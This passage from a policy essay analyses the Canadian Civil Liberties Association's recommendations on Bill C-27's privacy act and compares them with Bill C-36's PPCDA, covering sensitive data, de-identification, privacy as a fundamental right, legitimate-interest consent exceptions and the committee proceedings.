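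These cases show that a regulator can sometimes act against facial recognition under existing law, but only after a company has scanned people's faces. Naming biometric data as sensitive in the CPPA would have made it much harder for a shopping centre to decide beforehand that its cameras collected nothing sensitive and that shoppers had consented by walking in.

### What Bill C-36 changes

The successor bill, the PPCDA, gives CCLA most of what it wanted on sensitive information. According to Gowling WLG's comparison of the two bills, *From CPPA (Bill C-27) to PPCDA (Bill C-36)* (2026), the PPCDA defines information as sensitive when, in the circumstances, an individual has "a heightened expectation of privacy" in it. Its examples include children's information, health and genetic information, racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership and sexual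 orientation. This combination of a general definition and examples is close to what Bennett recommended.

The PPCDA's examples of sensitive information do not include financial data, but the list is open and a bank statement could easily qualify. CCLA's brief had said that the GDPR treats financial data as sensitive, but the GDPR's list of special categories does not include them. The PPCDA lists biometric information if it "is capable of uniquely identifying the individual", which should cover a stored face scan. A shopping centre whose software estimates age and gender and immediately discards the image might argue that its data do not meet this condition. CCLA had asked for biometric data to be listed without it.

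The PPCDA keeps C-27's definition of de-identified data, so removing Ruth's name and email address would still be enough to de-identify her information. It replaces the list in section 2(3) with a statement that de-identified information "does not cease to be personal information". Individual sections can still make exceptions, as section 63(2) does for certain requests from individuals. Bill C-36's table of provisions has no heading for disclosures for socially beneficial purposes, which suggests that the government has dropped section 39 rather than add the controls that Scassa and the joint brief proposed.

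The critics who found the anonymization standard too strict have largely gotten what they wanted. The PPCDA treats information as anonymized if there is "no reasonably foreseeable risk in the circumstances" that someone could identify an individual from it, and drops the reference to generally accepted best practices. Section 6(5) still puts such information outside the Act and does not provide for the audits that Geist wanted to accompany a lower standard.

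In the Canadian Civil Liberties Association's June 2026 statement, Tamir Israel objected that businesses could "retain personal data indefinitely if superficially de-identified". "Superficially" is fair, because the record of customer 7731 would meet the bill's definition of de-identified data. The claim about retention is harder to assess because CCLA did not say which provision would allow it. The definition of "dispose" does not support the claim, since it still requires deletion or anonymization. C-27 applied its retention limit to de-identified information, so if Israel is right, Bill C-36 is weaker than its predecessor on this point. The pharmacy could then keep Ruth's birth date, postal code and purchases for decades, and each new data leak would give someone another chance to match them to her name.

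## Why did CCLA want privacy recognised as a human right?

CCLA believed that the CPPA treated privacy as one interest to weigh against business needs, and that business needs would often outweigh it. It wanted Parliament to recognise privacy as a fundamental human right and to remove the parts of the Act that favoured business. In October 2023 the government agreed to the first request but not the second. Some of the removals CCLA asked for would have weakened the protection it wanted to strengthen.

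### The argument for a right

Konikoff and colleagues say privacy is a "gateway right" because all other rights suffer without it. For example, an employee who suspects her employer can see which union websites she visits may stop visiting them and lose some of her freedom of association, even though nobody has forbidden her to visit them. They note that privacy has quasi-constitutional status in Canada and that the Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people from unreasonable search and seizure. But the Charter restricts governments, not private businesses, so a customer's protection against a shop or a lender depends mainly on ordinary statutes.

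Bill C-27's preamble described the protection of privacy interests as "essential to individual autonomy and dignity". CCLA approved of the sentiment but objected that the CPPA did not turn it into an effective right. Konikoff and colleagues wrote that the Act instead weighed privacy against commercial interests and "allows commercial interests to win". They expected this because businesses already have much more control over personal data than the people it describes, and the CPPA left the balancing to businesses.

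CCLA's argument included the inaccurate claim that the substance of the CPPA did not explicitly mention the right to privacy. Section 5, the Act's purpose clause, required the rules to recognise both individuals' "right of privacy" and "the need of organizations" to handle personal information for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The clause did not call the right of privacy "fundamental" or indicate whether it took priority over organizations' needs. PIPEDA's purpose clause has nearly the same wording, so the CPPA would have kept the existing balance.

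CCLA's underlying claim is that a right weighs more than an interest. Suppose an online lender could earn an extra $3 million a year by recording how 100,000 applicants type and scroll, and using this to guess who will repay. Each applicant would lose a little privacy. If privacy is only an interest, the $3 million might well outweigh that loss, but if it is a right, the lender first has to justify interfering with it, for instance by showing that it could not assess applicants less intrusively.

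But even a fundamental right has limits. CCLA wrote that individual privacy "must" prevail over commercial interests. That goes further than European law, under which courts weigh data protection against other rights and interests. Few people would want to stop a lender from checking applications for stolen identities without asking the applicants, even though the lender has a commercial motive.

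### What a purpose clause does

Under section 12 of the federal *Interpretation Act* (1985), courts read every law in the way that best achieves its purposes. Section 13 makes the preamble a part of the law that explains those purposes. A purpose clause therefore matters most when the wording of another section has more than one reasonable meaning.

A law's purpose cannot override its clear wording. *"Purposive" Does Not Equal "Generous"* (2020), a post on the law blog Double Aspect, discusses a case in which a woman named Hillier argued that the Interpretation Act supported a generous reading of a law on benefits. Justice Stratas rejected her argument. The post maintains that courts should use a law's purpose only to guide how they read its text.

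Section 18(3) of the CPPA let a business use personal information without consent if its "legitimate interest" outweighed any potential adverse effect on the individual. The Act did not define a legitimate interest or explain how to weigh it against a loss of privacy. Recommendation 1 would have put a fundamental right to privacy in the preamble and section 5, which might have led a court to require a stronger reason from the business. The court still could not have required consent, because section 18(3) plainly removed that requirement.

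The preamble belonged to Bill C-27 as a whole, and the Privacy Commissioner pointed out that neither the CPPA nor AIDA would contain it once enacted. Amending section 5 was therefore the more valuable half of Recommendation 1.

### Section 12 and the limits on consent

Recommendations 4 to 6 concerned section 12, under which an organisation could handle personal information only if a reasonable person would consider both its purposes and its methods appropriate. Anyone applying this test had to take five factors into account:

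- (a) how sensitive the information was;
- (b) whether the purposes represented legitimate business needs;
- (c) how effectively the collection, use or disclosure met those needs;
- (d) whether less intrusive means existed "at a comparable cost and with comparable benefits";
- (e) whether the loss of privacy was proportionate to the benefits, given what the organisation had done to reduce that loss.

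Recommendation 4 would have deleted factors (b) and (c) from section 12, Recommendation 5 the words about cost and benefits in (d), and Recommendation 6 all of (e). Konikoff and colleagues said that the section "contains consent exemptions" and that the factors could let businesses avoid asking for consent.

This is a misreading. Section 12 applied "whether or not consent is required", words that CCLA itself quoted. The law firm Dentons explains in *Canada's Federal Privacy Reform* (2023) that an organisation had to pass the section's test even if it had consent or could rely on an exception. PIPEDA already has a similar rule, and the Privacy Commissioner has used it against businesses. In an investigation of the Tim Hortons app, the Commissioner found that the coffee chain had collected detailed location data for a purpose that a reasonable person would not consider appropriate. The data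 could reveal visits to a medical clinic, for example, or suggest someone's religious beliefs. Dentons objected that the Commissioner had relied on what the company might do with the data, when the evidence indicated that it had not made such inferences.

CCLA's deletions would have removed some useful arguments for privacy. For example, a lender might track applicants' phones for six months, with their consent, and find that this raises the accuracy of its predictions from 81% to 82%. Factor (c) would count against the lender because the tracking hardly works, and factor (e) would too, because one percentage point is a small benefit compared with the loss of privacy from recording everywhere a person has been. If both factors had been deleted, as CCLA wanted, the Commissioner could still have considered these points under the general test of what a reasonable person would find appropriate,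 but the Act would no longer have required it.

The factors also resemble the test Canadian courts apply when a government limits a Charter right. Courts ask whether the government's aim is important enough, whether the measure serves that aim, whether it limits the right as little as reasonably possible, and whether its harm is proportionate to its benefits. It is odd that CCLA wanted to treat privacy as a right but also to delete most of a similar test.

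Recommendation 5 makes more sense. If checking bank statements cost the lender $4 per applicant and tracking phones cost 10 cents, the lender could argue that bank statements, though less intrusive, did not have a comparable cost. Under CCLA's wording, the lender could not have rejected bank statements because of that difference. But it also could not have rejected them if they cost $400 per applicant, so "at a reasonable cost" might have been a better amendment.

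### Section 18 and the exceptions to consent

Subsections 18(1) and (2) let an organisation collect or use personal information without a person's knowledge or consent for certain business activities, such as providing a product the person had requested, keeping networks secure and making products safe. Paragraph 18(2)(d) added "any other prescribed activity", so cabinet could extend the list by regulation. Recommendation 7 would have deleted that paragraph, and Recommendation 8 the legitimate interest exception in subsection 18(3).

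CCLA called these provisions "an affront to meaningful consent". It feared that a corporation might take "legitimate interest" to mean "maximizing profit", and objected that businesses would judge for themselves whether their interests outweighed the harm.

CCLA quoted section 18(3) without its last two conditions, which were that a reasonable person would expect the collection or use, and that the organisation was not trying to influence the individual's behaviour or decisions. Section 18(4) required the organisation, before collecting or using the information, to identify likely adverse effects on the individual, take reasonable measures to reduce them, and comply with any further requirements in regulations. Under section 18(5), it had to record this assessment and give the Commissioner a copy on request. Section 62 also required it to publicly describe the activities for which it relied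 on a legitimate interest.

These conditions would have excluded both of the confusing practices that CCLA mentioned in its discussion of consent. Section 18(3) covered only collection and use, not disclosure, so it would not have applied to selling data to third parties. Building customer profiles for advertising would have been excluded because advertising normally aims to influence what people buy.

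The case is harder if the lender wants to use old loan applications to train a new AI scoring model. It could argue that applicants would expect this and that the training itself influences nobody. It would have to write down the risks, such as a data leak, and reduce them. But the applicants would not receive a copy of the assessment, and they would probably never know about the training unless they read the lender's public notice. CCLA was therefore right that the business would make the first and often only decision, because the Commissioner would have to know enough to ask for the assessment.

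The business case for the exception is that consent often protects people poorly. Éloïse Gratton, a privacy lawyer at the firm BLG, argued in testimony that people do not have time to read long, complex privacy policies (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #91 for Industry, Science and Technology*). She wanted the law to reserve consent for situations that need it and to protect people elsewhere through measures such as risk assessments and penalties. Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, a critic of the bill, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the privacy policies for Google and its main websites came to 38 pages when she last counted.

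Konikoff did not accept that people could tire of consent, which he called "an ongoing process", but he acknowledged that it was hard to get them to engage with "very boring, very stuffy" policies. This does not really answer Gratton, because if the lender had to ask permission to train its model, it would probably add a paragraph to its application form, and most applicants would agree without reading it.

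Some business lawyers found the exception too narrow. Sookman (2023), in *Government proposals to amend CPPA and AIDA*, argued that it favoured technologies already in use and might leave search engines and generative AI systems without a legal basis for gathering personal information from public sources. The Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a consumer group, instead wanted to remove section 18 entirely. Its director, John Lawford, said the bill had imported legitimate interest from European law without the fundamental right that limits it there.

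CCLA did not propose the compromise of a right to object. European law lets people object when a business relies on a legitimate interest, and the business must then stop unless it has compelling grounds. A similar right in section 18(3) would have given the loan applicants some control without requiring the lender to ask everyone first.

The CCLA was more flexible about paragraph 18(2)(d), which covered "any other prescribed activity". A committee member told Konikoff that the Privacy Commissioner wanted to keep the paragraph but limit it to activities necessary for a specific purpose. Konikoff replied that Parliament could either delete it or restrict it more clearly. Either change would have helped, although section 18(1) already required that any activity cabinet added be one that people would expect and that did not aim to influence them.

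### The minister's offer and the committee's votes

François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, told the committee on 26 September 2023 that the government would propose recognising a fundamental right to privacy. Two days later the Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, asked for the right to be recognised in both the preamble and the purpose clause, according to the House of Commons of Canada's record. The minister sent the committee a summary of his amendments in early October and the wording on 20 October. His amendments to the CPPA would recognise the fundamental right, protect children more strongly, and give the Commissioner more flexibility to settle cases through compliance agreements.

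The amendment to section 5 added the word "fundamental" but did not rank privacy above business needs. On 17 October, Conservative MP Rick Perkins objected that the word "and" in section 5 still made the two equal (*Evidence, Number 089*, 2023). Mark Schaan, a senior official at ISED, replied that the needs of organisations would not come "at the expense of" the fundamental right. Perkins pointed out that the amendment did not include those words. However, section 5 did contrast a "right" with a "need", which would have given a court some basis for Schaan's reading.

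On 2 November Konikoff welcomed the minister's offer. When Perkins asked whether the wording should make privacy superior to business needs, Konikoff said he would have to review it. He thought the "biggest weak spot" was that the government had not extended the right to AIDA. The complaint was fair, but he left out a central point of CCLA's own brief, which had objected to the balance in the CPPA.

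Daniel Therrien, a former Privacy Commissioner, took that point further at the October hearing where Gratton testified. He was satisfied with section 5 as the minister proposed to amend it, but said that sections 12 and 94 also had to reflect a fundamental right. The balancing in each case would happen under section 12. Section 94 listed the breaches that could lead to a fine but omitted the basic rule in section 12(1), so a business that used data for an inappropriate purpose would have risked an order but not a fine under section 94. Therrien disagreed with CCLA about legitimate interest, which he thought was compatible with a fundamental right if the rest of the Act protected that right properly.

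His approach seems better than CCLA's. It would have strengthened the test in section 12 and given businesses a financial reason to respect it, whereas CCLA would have removed most of the test and did not ask for fines.

The minister proposed one important change to section 12, which would have required organisations to consider "all relevant factors", with the existing five as examples. This would have let the Commissioner consider harm to a group, for example, but business needs would have stayed on the list. Dentons complained that the change gave the Commissioner too much discretion and made the law less predictable for businesses.

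The committee began voting on amendments in April 2024. Brad Vis, a Conservative MP, moved to put a preamble inside the CPPA that referred to "the fundamental right to privacy", which would have solved the problem the Commissioner had identified. He quoted Konikoff in support (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #116 for Industry, Science and Technology*). The debate was mostly about another phrase in the amendment, on the best interests of children, which the government first tried to replace and then accepted. On 10 April the committee adopted the amendment and kept the reference to the fundamental right (*Evidence, Number 117*, 2024). Vis cited CCLA's brief again on 29 April when he moved a definition of sensitive information (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #120 for Industry, Science and Technology*).

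The committee got little further before it paused its study on 29 May. Gowling WLG counted 11 amendments considered by then, and one member had put the total at about 250. The committee was still working through the early amendments to clause 2, which contained the whole CPPA, so it almost certainly never voted on sections 5, 12 or 18. Mondaq's *Bill C-27 timeline of developments* reports that in November the committee extended the pause until at least February 2025. The bill, including its new preamble, died in January.

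### The right to privacy in Bill C-36

In its June 2026 statement, the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) said that Bill C-36 also claims to recognise privacy as a "fundamental right", but called this recognition "purely rhetorical" because other provisions undermine it. This criticism is close to Therrien's argument that a fundamental right needs support from the rest of the Act, so it need not conflict with CCLA's 2023 requests, the first of which was recognition.

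In the same statement, Tamir Israel objected that the bill "embeds commercial interests and trade obligations as core considerations" in how the law would apply, but he did not cite any sections. The text of Bill C-36 gives some support to the part about commerce. Its summary describes protecting personal information "while taking into account the need of organizations" to use it, and the PPCDA's full title begins "An Act to support and promote digital commerce". C-27 had used almost the same title for the CPPA, with "electronic" instead of "digital". Israel may also have been referring to the bill's three sections headed "Factors to take into account", one for each part of the new regulator.

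Such factors could matter in practice. If the regulator wanted to stop the lender from sending applications to a scoring company in the United States, the lender might argue that the order conflicted with Canada's trade commitments on cross-border data. The regulator could consider that argument and still reject it, and Canada has to respect its trade agreements anyway. But if the regulator must consider trade every time, businesses can always raise the argument, and calling privacy "fundamental" is not enough by itself to defeat it.

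The government presents the bill as a "cornerstone" of its national AI strategy. According to CCLA, the government aims to give Canadians more control over their data so that they trust AI tools and use them more. Privacy and commerce can support each other, since people may avoid a lender they do not trust. But this reasoning is less helpful when a profitable use of data harms people who never find out.

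The legitimate interest exception also returns and, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq, now covers disclosure as well as collection and use. If so, CCLA's old worry about businesses sharing data with third parties has become more realistic, though much depends on the exception's conditions.

In Recommendation 10, CCLA also asked Parliament to change enforcement by stopping the industry minister from recommending members of C-27's privacy tribunal, requiring a judge's order before the tribunal could keep a ruling private to protect confidential information, and allowing appeals to a court. The Wire Report's *Privacy tribunal unlikely to get through INDU's look at Bill C-27* (2024) predicted that the tribunal would be defeated in committee anyway.

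Bill C-36 would instead give the main regulatory role to a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, which a separate bill, C-34, would create. According to Gowling WLG, cabinet would appoint its five full-time members. Within the Commission, a Commissioner would investigate complaints, and a separate Division would have its own powers, including approving certification programmes.

CCLA says this dilutes the Privacy Commissioner's role as "steward of commercial privacy protections", although it welcomes the bill's "much over-due enforcement mechanisms". Cabinet also appoints the present Commissioner, but only after consulting party leaders and getting both houses of Parliament to approve. A larger body could bring more staff and expertise to a complaint about an AI lender. But it would have to divide its attention between privacy and online safety, which can conflict, for example when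 a social media company collects identity documents to check users' ages.
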